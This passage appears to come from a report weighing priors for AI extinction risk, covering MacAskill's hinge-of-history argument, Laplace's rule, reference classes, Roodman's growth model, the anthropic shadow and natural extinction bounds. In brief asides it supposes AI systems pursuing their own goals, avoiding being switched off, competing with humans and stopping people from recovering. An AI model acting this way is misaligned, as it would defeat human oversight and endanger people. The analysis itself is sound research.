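MacAskill's version of the argument uses people instead of centuries. He asks whether we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. He defines a person's influence as the amount of good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or time directly. To set the prior, he assumes that each of us should reason as if we were a random member of the population. By this rule, the prior probability that you are one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, a trillion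 trillion people may be still to come, and the prior probability of being among the most influential million is one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior probability is one in 100 million.

Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill doesn't think anyone has evidence that strong. Statisticians call a ratio of 100 "decisive", and on reasonable assumptions, a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance (a p-value of 0.05) has a ratio of about 3. He sees no reason to give the arguments about superintelligence much more weight than one such trial, because they are informal, they don't rest on a well-understood mechanism, and few outside critics have examined them in depth. If he is right, it would take five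 independent arguments of that strength to raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 15%, and nine to raise 1 in 100,000 that far, but the actual arguments overlap a good deal.

The comparison with a trial is a bit strange, though. A p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence because chance alone produces a result that strong one time in twenty. With AI risk, people doubt what follows from the observation that companies are trying to build machines more capable than people, not whether chance produced that observation. A general rule about informal arguments can't settle that doubt.

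MacAskill also thinks the conclusion is "fishy", which is worse than being unlikely. Suppose someone deals a pack of cards and they come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, suit by suit. If the pack was shuffled, this order is as likely as any other. But the rival explanation is that nobody shuffled it, and even if that had only a 1 in 1,000 chance beforehand, it is now almost certainly true. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most influential moment in history should consider whether they have reasoned badly.

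People do make this mistake. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the feudal lords because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The ruler did go on to unify China, so the moment was important, but hardly the most important in history. Nearby events tend to look more important than distant ones, and people who want the world to take extinction more seriously, as MacAskill says he does, have a motive to exaggerate.

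### Living near the beginning

The prior of 1 in 100,000 comes from treating all centuries as alike before looking at their differences, but this one is plainly unusual. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we live very near the beginning, when everyone is on one planet and a decision could still affect everything that follows. For most of the past few million years there were few humans and very little technological progress. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and the first programmable electronic computers are less than a century old.

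Karnofsky thinks it is reasonable to expect humanity to launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10% chance of doing so within the next 10,000. Either way, the chance of it happening in any given century is about 1 in 1,000. He admits that his own estimate is still about a hundred times higher, so he has to justify the difference.

MacAskill, arguing the other side, reaches much the same figure. He considers rapid economic and technological growth the best reason to think the present is special. The economy can't keep growing at near its current rate for 10,000 years, since even 2% a year would produce 10^19 economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, we should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us.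 Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries again gives 1 in 1,000 per century.

So once the two have taken our early position into account, they largely agree about the prior and disagree about the remaining factor of about 176. MacAskill objects that fast growth singles out the next few thousand years but not the present century. Getting any further requires arguing that AI in particular will be decisive and that it will arrive soon.

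Karnofsky also objects more generally to arguments of this kind. Somebody presumably will live in the most important century, and he distrusts any rule that would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that is right in 999 centuries out of 1,000 is very accurate. But its one failure would come in the century when a mistake would do the most harm, so there is good reason to look at the details before applying it.

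### Why this is a different claim from AI catastrophe

Even if this century is very unlikely to be the most important, it doesn't follow that AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity this century. AI could make this the most important century by going extremely well. It could also transform the world this century and matter less than some later invention. And if a catastrophe were coming and nobody could do anything about it, people alive now would all die without having had any special influence in MacAskill's sense.

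A low prior for MacAskill's claim also can't be a low prior for extinction, because of how he defines the claim. It is that we are among the most influential people *out of an astronomical number who will ever live*. If AI killed everyone in 2080, there would be no astronomical number, and the claim would be false. Andreas Mogensen makes this objection in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), and adds that if we knew MacAskill's claim was true, reducing the risk of extinction this century would have no urgency. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who coined the phrase "hinge of history", used it to mean nearly the opposite, a dangerous period that humanity might not survive.

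One possible repair is to require only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for early extinction. Mogensen shows that this greatly changes the prior. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions. The prior probability of being among the most influential million is the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, which is very different from 1 divided by the average of *N*.

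Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people follow. The average of *N* is about 9 × 10^17, and its reciprocal is roughly one in a million trillion, which is MacAskill's figure. But if the present generation is the last, *N* is only 7,700, so a 10% chance of that contributes 1 in 77,000 to the average of 1/*N*. Using the average of 1/*N* therefore raises the prior by at least thirteen orders of magnitude, as Mogensen says.

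The 10% is an assumption, and a sceptic can replace it with one in a million. The prior is then about 1 in 8 billion, still more than 100 million times MacAskill's figure. The calculation needs some probability of early extinction as an input, so nobody can use the resulting prior to show that early extinction is unlikely.

A sceptic could instead apply the same rule to people who have already lived. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the chance of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that this matters little when deciding what to do next, and that MacAskill himself thinks people today have more influence than anyone before them.

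MacAskill's one conclusion about AI is that if superintelligence is coming soon and will decide the whole future, then people who can affect it now are among the most influential ever. Anyone who denies that people today are so influential has to reject some part of that story. They might decide that AI will arrive later, or that nobody today can affect how it turns out, and neither would make a catastrophe less likely. MacAskill is mainly interested in whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for their successors, which depends on timing.

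### Laplace's rule and failed attempts

Karnofsky's other numerical argument starts from the fact that researchers have tried for decades to build human-level AI and haven't succeeded. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* turns a record like this into a probability. In the traditional example, you estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of *n* days. For AI, the repeated event is failure, and we want the probability that the failures end.

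1. Assume that each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that before any trials every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
2. If the chance is *p*, then *n* failures in a row have probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A run of failures therefore makes small values of *p* more likely than large ones.
3. Average *p* over its updated distribution. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). With *s* successes in *n* trials, it is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

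The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials, after *n* failures, is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). People usually date the field of AI to 1956, so by 2021 there had been about 65 years of failure. The rule gives a chance of 15/81, or about 19%, of success by 2036.

This estimate is far too high because of the assumption in step 1. In 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Some pioneers were very optimistic, but nobody had grounds to be.

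The obvious repair is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is *f*, and the prior keeps the same general shape, then after *n* failures:

chance of success next year = 1/(*n* + 1/*f*)

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1). The table gives this chance as of 2021, counting each calendar year as one trial. The figures are this report's own calculations.

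| Chance assumed for the first year | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 19% | 37% | 54% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 19% | 33% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed this approach in a 2021 report on *semi-informative priors*. He imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began and received only a yearly update on how long people had been trying, how much they had invested and whether they had succeeded. Karnofsky reports Davidson's best estimates of the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work that people can, as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. His ranges were wide, from 1% to 18% for 2036 and from 5% to 35% for 2100.

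Davidson also tried measuring trials in researchers' time and computing power instead of years. Both had grown quickly, so the next few decades would contain a large share of all the effort made up to then. This remains true even if we assume that humanity has implicitly been trying to build AI since civilisation began 10,000 years ago. A few decades of failure are therefore weak evidence against success in the next few.

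These numbers are now out of date. In 2021, Karnofsky gave speech recognition and image classification as examples of AI that could compete with people. Four years later, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody has yet built a system that can do all the work of scientific research without people. Davidson's isolated observer would hear only that investment had risen and that nobody had succeeded. If the observer counted calendar years and started from 1 in 300, five more years without success would lower the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 365 to 1 in 370. Anyone who has watched what AI systems learned to do in those five years has far better evidence, whether they think it raises or lowers the chance.

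The estimates still matter to the argument from ridiculousness because they show what a cautious prior looks like for somebody who knows almost nothing. They concern only the arrival of AGI, so a sceptic can accept them and still think a catastrophe improbable. But if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe by then below one in a million would have to give less than a 1 in 200,000 chance that AGI leads to catastrophe if somebody builds it. Neither the number of centuries nor the number of failed attempts supports such a low figure.

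The same method gives another prior for the hinge of history. Toby Ord proposed treating the most influential time as something like an event that can happen only once and hasn't happened yet. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule gives the next century a chance of roughly 1 in 3,000, however many people live in the future. Ord preferred a variant that gives about half that chance. MacAskill objects that the result depends heavily on which cases one counts, and that the method would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. The same defect makes Laplace's rule so overconfident about 1956.

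### Which past cases count

Every prior in this debate depends on a reference class, and there are many to choose from. Suppose we apply Laplace's rule to the records of three such classes. The counts below are invented, since there is no agreed list for any of them.

| Reference class | Invented record | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Movements that predicted the end of the world | 0 catastrophes in 1,000 cases | about 0.1% |
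| Technologies that people feared would end humanity | 0 catastrophes in 20 cases | about 4.5% |
| Species that met a more capable competitor | 10 disasters in 20 cases | 50% |

AI belongs in all three classes. It is a feared technology, and some people predict that it will end the world. If it becomes more capable than people and pursues its own goals, humans will also be a species with a more capable competitor. Neanderthals died out after our ancestors spread into their territory, and chimpanzees now survive largely because we let them. Rats and dogs have benefited greatly from us, so the record for this third class isn't uniformly bad.

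The first two records have a selection effect, because if one of those catastrophes had happened, nobody would be here to count it. But even if we take them at face value, a sceptic who appeals to past technologies gets a probability of 4.5% from this record, far above one in a million. Reaching one in a million by Laplace's rule would take about a million harmless cases.

The sceptic can reply that Laplace's rule starts too high, as it did for AI in 1956, and that a new technology should start with perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity. After 20 harmless technologies, the modified formula gives 1 in 1,020. This may be a better estimate, but it is low almost entirely because of the starting figure, which the 20 harmless cases barely changed.

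Averaging the classes doesn't produce a tiny probability either. If someone gives the competing-species class a weight of only 1% and the other classes contribute nothing, the chance of disaster is still 0.5%. For that chance to fall below one in a million, the weight has to be less than 1 in 500,000.

A sceptic may well consider that weight fair. Rats and Neanderthals evolved, whereas people design AI systems, and a designed system may have no reason to compete with anybody. Koçak and colleagues found optimists on Fridman's podcast arguing that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals. Proponents of the risk answer that nearly any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The weight on the competing-species class depends on which side is right, so the sceptic can't use the resulting prior as a reason to skip that argument.

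Alex Flint chose another reference class in a 2021 essay on AI risk for "epistemic minimalists". According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), one of his four premises is that rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger. Many societies have collapsed after meeting a stronger one. But humanity survived every such shift, usually because the stronger society was human too, so the class suggests a high probability of disaster for the weaker side but provides little evidence about extinction. The choice of class also changes which claims seem extraordinary. Saying that a new invention is more dangerous than any earlier technology sounds bold, but much less so if the invention is also more powerful than any earlier one. Nuclear weapons, for example, are more dangerous than artillery because they are more powerful.

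No rule determines which reference class is correct. Narrowing the class removes cases that have little to do with AI, but it leaves few cases to count. It is reasonable to try several classes and check whether the answer changes. Here the estimated chance of disaster ranges from 0.1% to 50% depending on the class, and that range is more informative than any single estimate.

### Tiny probabilities and percentages

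Some sceptics think that the probabilities in this debate are too high because of the way people write them. Probabilities usually come as percentages, so someone who thinks a risk is tiny will say 1%, or perhaps 0.1%, because writing 0.0000001% feels silly. But people describe the size of the universe in powers of ten, and readily say that it could hold 10^30 of something. When they multiply the number of future lives by the probability of saving them, the number of lives can be extremely large, while the probability is no lower than the smallest percentage that looks normal. One sceptic who argued this way thought there was a good case for putting the chance that AI safety work is effective below 10^−50, which is a different quantity from the chance that the catastrophe will happen.

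This is partly right. A person who says "1%" may mean only "very unlikely", and may not have considered whether they would rather say 1 in 10,000. It helps to state such probabilities as "one in so many" and compare them with something familiar. One in 100 million is roughly the chance of winning a lottery, and few people who say "1%" about AI would switch to that figure without thinking.

But the bias, if it exists, doesn't determine the right number. Powers of ten have the opposite fault, because 10^−50 is as easy to write as 10^−5. The first is about the chance that a fair coin lands heads 166 times in a row, and the second is about the chance of 17 heads in a row. Somebody who writes the first needs far more evidence than somebody who writes the second, and the notation hides that difference.

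Extreme confidence needs justification, by the same rule that Andreessen applied to extraordinary claims. A sceptic who first puts the risk at 10% and then lowers it to one in a million needs evidence at least 100,000 times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't. A sceptic who starts at one in a million doesn't need that evidence, but has to say which simple view of the matter gives such a low prior. People can be this confident about a lottery because they know how many tickets there are. Difficult questions about world events offer no such count, and forecasters who claimed certainty about them were wrong about 16% of the time.

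A sceptic could still justify a tiny probability by breaking the catastrophe into steps. If it needs six things to happen, and each has a 10% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the total is one in a million. At 50% per step, the total is about 1.6%. In the case for AI risk, later steps tend to become more likely once earlier ones have happened, because a system much more capable than people would be better at persuasion, hacking and planning all at once. There may also be more than one route to the same disaster, which would raise the total. A sceptic who wants one in a million therefore has to argue about AI in detail, defending something like 10% at every step and ruling out the other routes.

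## The argument from the long record of human progress

The easiest reply to a warning that the world might end is that it never has. Famines, plagues and world wars killed enormous numbers of people, but the survivors went on to produce more than before. Bob, the sceptic in *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, relies mainly on a version of this reply that points to the 12,000-year rise in what people consume. The rise follows a simple mathematical curve, which Bob extends to conclude that the future will probably hold a lot that humans like. Extinction would break the trend, so he counts the trend as strong evidence against it. He adds that Alice, who is worried, has no comparable trend to support her view, because AI has so far become more useful to people over time.

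The author admits that most people who share Bob's feeling have never seen the curve and just have a sense that civilisation keeps getting bigger. But much of the argument's force comes from the curve. One commenter noted that a prediction that a quantity will follow a particular line is very specific, so it deserves more credit when it succeeds than a vague expectation of growth does.

### A straight line on a log-log plot

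Bob's curve seems to be the one that *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The data start in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and end in 2019 at about $74 trillion. The early figures are educated guesses.

If output grew by the same percentage every year, it would form a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis goes up in powers of ten. World output doesn't, because the growth rate has itself risen. The simplest way to describe this is to let the growth rate depend on the size of the economy, *Y*:

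growth rate of *Y* = *a* × *Y*^*b*, with *b* greater than 0

The solution is a power law in the time remaining until some fixed date *T*:

*Y* = *A* / (*T* − *t*)^*k*, where *k* = 1/*b*

Here *t* is the current date and *A* is a constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log *Y* = log *A* − *k* × log(*T* − *t*)

This equation gives a straight line when the logarithm of output is plotted against the logarithm of the years left until *T*. In Roodman's fit, *T* is 2047, and his figures imply that *k* is about 1.79, so output rises about 61-fold each time the years remaining fall to a tenth of what they were. The growth rate at time *t* is *k*/(*T* − *t*).

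| Date | Years left | Output on the line | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | about 12,000 | $1.5 billion | 0.015% |
| 1047 | 1,000 | $130 billion | 0.18% |
| 1947 | 100 | $8 trillion | 1.8% |
| 2037 | 10 | $500 trillion | 18% |
| 2046 | 1 | $31 quadrillion | 179% |

One reason to expect economic growth to accelerate is that richer societies invest more in finding new technologies, which are ideas that everyone can use at once. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. The economy can then invest four times as much, adding 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input grows from 2 units to 6, and output rises to 36.

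### The line stops in 2047

As the date approaches 2047, *T* − *t* approaches zero and output goes to infinity. After 2047, *T* − *t* is negative, and a negative number raised to the power 1.79 isn't a real number. The formula therefore can't be used to predict prosperity, or anything else, in 2048.

Bob's author points this out in a footnote and says Bob will need a new model. A commenter said more bluntly that anyone who trusts the line should expect something completely unprecedented in less than 30 years. Bob found an AI catastrophe too strange to believe, but the curve he cites against it has the world economy growing by 18% a year in 2037 and then expanding sixtyfold in nine years. He can't use that curve as evidence for business as usual.

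Adding random shocks to the model doesn't prevent the explosion. Roodman built a version that includes them and simulated 10,000 possible futures from 2019. The median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that it would never come was 1 in 10^69. He interprets the infinity as a sign that the model loses accuracy beyond a certain range, as pre-Einstein physics does near the speed of light, rather than as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

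He concludes that the human economy is unstable and might "spike or plunge". He considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, and mentions an "AI dystopia" as one way the process could run out of control. He has studied the same trend as Bob and sees it as a reason to take extreme futures seriously, including bad ones.

### If the curve flattens

The sceptic's best reply is that curves like this flatten. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) repeated the exercise with data up to 2023. It found that this kind of runaway population growth began only around 1700, would have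 reached infinity in 2030 if it had continued, and has now ended.

Output has also fallen behind its trend line. The formula gives a growth rate of about 6.4% for 2019, but the world economy had taken the previous 19 years to double, or about 3.7% growth a year. Roodman found that growth since 1990 has been slower than his model predicts from earlier history, and that growth in the 19th century was faster than it predicts.

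In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson examines which past pattern to extend when judging whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. World growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so a naive extrapolation gives 30% within decades. But in the richest countries, income per person has grown by a steady 2% a year for about 150 years, with no sign of speeding up.

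He explains both facts with one feedback loop. For most of history, more ideas produced more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop, and growth became steady. AI that could replace human workers and researchers would restore the loop, because extra output could then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. He calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and also finds stagnation highly plausible, since population growth is slowing and ideas are getting harder to find.

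Economists are more doubtful. In the survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. The experts received growth figures only for the 20th century and answered no questions about AI, so the survey is weak evidence about what AI would do. Karnofsky, whose foundation published both reports, thinks the lack of much acceleration over the past 200 years could be a "blip", though he too warns against putting much weight on the projection.

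If the growth curve flattens, it no longer reaches infinity, and for population this has already happened. But a sceptic who accepts the flattening can no longer appeal to a 12,000-year law, only to about 150 years of steady growth. The most convincing explanation for that steadiness is that people stopped turning extra output into extra people. AI companies are trying to build something that could take the place of those extra people. The steady trend may well continue if they fail, but a sceptic who expects them to fail is relying on a forecast about AI rather than on the trend.

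### Output that people don't consume

Even if output keeps rising, people may not be the ones who benefit. One commenter on the post argued that the graph is evidence only that the future will contain many things somebody made on purpose. A future full of enormous machines making paperclips would fit that description. Another pointed out that nearly everyone who contributed to the graph is dead, and that the goods passed to their most capable descendants. If AI systems count as descendants, the trend could continue without any humans.

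Rising output has gone to people for 12,000 years, which is some reason to expect that it will continue to. But for most of that time, according to Roodman, world output grew mainly because there were more people, most of whom lived barely above subsistence until 1800. Living standards hardly improved and may even have declined. People received the output because they did all the work and there was nobody else to consume it.

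If AI systems did the work, people could still own them and live on the proceeds. That would depend on people staying in control of the systems, which is what Alice and Bob disagree about. In the restored feedback loop, extra output is used to build more AI systems, and the loop runs equally fast whether or not people get a share of the output. Bob therefore can't infer from the trend in output whether people would get a share.

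### Hazards with no record

A trend also says little about a hazard that has only just appeared. If a hazard has a constant chance *h* of ending humanity in each century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries of it is

(1 − *h*)^*n*

The relevant *n* is the number of centuries for which the hazard has existed. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 0.8 centuries, and surviving them favours a hazard of 0.01% per century over one of 1% by a ratio of only about 1.008 to 1. Nobody has yet lived alongside AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything, so for that hazard *n* is zero and the ratio is exactly 1, which means that human survival so far doesn't favour either rate.

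*Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that the past century's technology made nuclear bombs possible, and says further breakthroughs will likely allow even more devastating weapons. A sceptic could respond by counting past technologies instead of centuries, but as with the reference classes considered earlier, a few dozen harmless cases can't justify a figure like one in a million.

The long record shows that people are good at recovering from disasters. After plagues and wars, enough survivors remained to rebuild, which should lower our estimate of the chance that an engineered disease would kill everybody. The record is less reassuring about an AI system that could detect people trying to recover and act to stop them.

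### What survivors can observe

For hazards that have existed all along, survival is real evidence, and the formula gives its strength. Twelve thousand years is 120 centuries.

| Hazard per century | Chance of surviving 120 centuries |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 29.9% |
| 10% | 0.0003% |

Survival is therefore about 3.3 times as likely under a hazard of 0.01% per century as under one of 1% (98.8% against 29.9%). Someone who initially thought the two hazards equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 77%, which is a smaller change than the massive shift Bob claims. The record practically rules out a constant hazard of 10% per century, but it is still quite compatible with one of 1%.

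Bob's argument would be stronger if it relied on the whole history of the species instead of economics. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and surviving that long favours the lower hazard by about 440 million to 1.

Some philosophers think even this is an illusion. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to examine the record, so every observer finds a history of survival. If we treat survival as guaranteed because someone is observing, it has a probability of 1 under both hazards. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and the record doesn't favour either hazard. A commenter on the post called the 12,000-year trend "essentially worthless" for this reason, arguing that a civilisation has at most one apocalypse and so can't learn from earlier ones.

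This selection effect applies only to extinction. People could have survived a permanent collapse of civilisation and known about it, so its absence from the record counts as evidence in the usual way.

### Does survival need a correction?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this effect the anthropic shadow. In *Anthropic Shadow*, they argue that estimates based on the observed frequency of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars systematically understate the danger from catastrophes that would leave no observers. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the effect and suggests that, because of it, a catastrophe may be long overdue and surprisingly small human actions could set it off.

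The most thorough criticism is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) by Teruji Thomas, a researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Thomas argues that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had different evidence.

In their main example, Ćirković and colleagues consider a planet where a supervolcano has a 1/2 chance of erupting before each generation, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Histories with many eruptions usually end in extinction, so survivors typically find that eruptions came before only 1 generation in 11. The true chance is 5.5 times the frequency they observe.

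Thomas accepts this calculation but thinks it is the wrong one for survivors to use. It starts from a known chance and derives what survivors will see, whereas actual survivors have to infer the chance from what they see. Suppose they look back over 11 generations, find exactly one eruption, and want to compare a chance of 1/2 with a chance of 1/11.

1. Life is 281 times as likely to survive 11 generations if the chance is 1/11. This favours the lower chance.
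2. Among histories that survive, a record of exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1/2. This favours the higher chance.
3. Combining the two gives 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11.

Someone who ignored the danger of extinction and treated eruptions like coin flips would also get 72 to 1. The supposed correction uses only the second of its two steps.

Defenders can say that the first step is illegitimate because nobody could have observed the alternative. Thomas replies by imagining Jill, who lives safely on Mars and learns the Earth's whole history. She could have found a dead planet, so the Earth's survival is plainly evidence for her. Jack lives on the Earth and knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact has anything to do with volcanoes, so they should reach the same estimate.

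The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette to test the idea that survival is no evidence about risk. You pick one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, then pull the trigger and survive. For a second round, you can keep the gun or switch. A player who keeps the gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because switching guarantees one shot with the dangerous gun. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun you held, you would have no reason to prefer keeping it.

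The dispute isn't quite settled. The essay concedes that the correction would work if there were a great many inhabited planets and you reasoned as a random observer from only those at the same stage of their planet's history, but it considers that choice of observers arbitrary. A commenter argued that we must take survival as given in our calculations because we can never find ourselves in a dead world, but later withdrew the argument. Thomas relies on the principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist, and he expects this to be controversial.

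The roulette case seems to refute the simple claim that survivors learn nothing. If so, Bob can take humanity's survival at face value for any hazard that humanity has actually faced. The selection effect would then weaken his argument much less than the objections about who receives the output and about new hazards do.

### How likely is natural extinction?

Humanity's survival record puts a firm upper limit on the rate of extinction from natural hazards. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant yearly extinction rate *μ*, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has, is about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. Accepting less certainty, or using the longer record of the genus *Homo*, gives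 tighter limits.

| Record used | Chance of so long a record at the limit | Limit per year | Limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in a million | 1 in 14,000 | about 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in ten | 1 in 87,000 | about 0.1% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | one in ten | 1 in 870,000 | about 0.01% |

These limits cover all natural causes combined, including undiscovered ones. They are also consistent with other evidence that depends less on human survival. The highest estimate cited for a typical mammal species is 1.8 extinctions per million years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

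To account for the selection effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried four models of how long a species needs before it can study its own past. If a species can reach that point early by luck, the effect is small. In the simplest model, the limits change by less than a factor of two, because a species that survived a high extinction rate would usually have developed science early and would look back on a short history. The limits fail only if early development is almost impossible, most obviously if science always takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years. They reject this as implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks the correction itself was a mistake and the original limits stand, so in practice the two sides agree.

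The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so they exclude nuclear war, man-made climate change and AI. Some cases are mixed, such as a natural disease that modern travel spreads around the world. Modern conditions would have to make such a disease at least 14 times as dangerous as the loosest limit allows, and 870 times as dangerous as the tightest allows, for its chance of causing extinction to exceed 1 in 1,000 per year.

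A sceptic can fairly use these figures against worries about asteroids, but they don't carry over to risks that people create. President Kennedy thought that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower figure implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that a century ago the existential danger from nuclear weapons might have seemed extremely implausible, and they urge caution before dismissing the risks from biotechnology and artificial general intelligence.

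## Discounting persuasive arguments because they may be wrong

If the economic trend can't reassure Bob, he has another reason to doubt Alice. Good theories often turn out to be wrong in ways nobody foresaw, so he can admit he has no answer to her case for an AI catastrophe and still not believe it. A LessWrong commenter who took this side said the Marxist arguments for the collapse of capitalism were probably strong and intuitive too. Another commenter replied that those arguments had always sounded vague.

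*Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, gives two clearer examples from science. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way heat moves through rock that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. This was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the effect of one ingredient, lithium-7. So experts do make unforeseen errors, but the error at Castle Bravo led them to underestimate the danger.

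### Epistemic learned helplessness

The best general defence of Bob's attitude is Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). It begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find people with the basic skill of believing arguments, by which he meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander thinks many people are better off without this skill.

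When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a different version of ancient history, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped switching sides after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky and all contradicted one another. They couldn't all be right, so feeling persuaded was evidently no guide to the truth about ancient history.

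Bayes' rule supports him. If a gifted writer can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, a convincing case has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should keep their prior. If the writer can do so for only 60% of false claims, the ratio is 1.5, which raises a probability of 1% to about 1.5%.

This is a much better reason for doubt than "that's science fiction", because Bob's claim about his own abilities is modest and often correct. Someone who has never studied machine learning may well be unable to tell a good argument about AI from a clever bad one. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

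But a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves Bob's probability unchanged, so if he would have given an AI catastrophe a 5% chance before he met Alice, he should still give it 5%. He should treat reassuring arguments the same way, because if he can't judge Alice's theory about why AI systems would resist being switched off, he can't judge LeCun's reasons for thinking they wouldn't either. Alexander could rely on what professional historians and archaeologists believed about Velikovsky's subject, but AI specialists disagree about the risk, so Bob has no comparable consensus.

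Nor can everyone follow the policy, since somebody has to check the arguments that the rest of us are ignoring.

### A formula for arguments that may fail

Ord and colleagues give a more exact way to discount an argument. Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens and A the event that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of a catastrophe, X, given that an argument, A, is sound. When an expert's report puts a risk at one in a billion, that figure is only P(X|A). A reader who wants the overall probability, P(X), also needs the chance that the report contains a serious flaw and the chance of catastrophe if it does.

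Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

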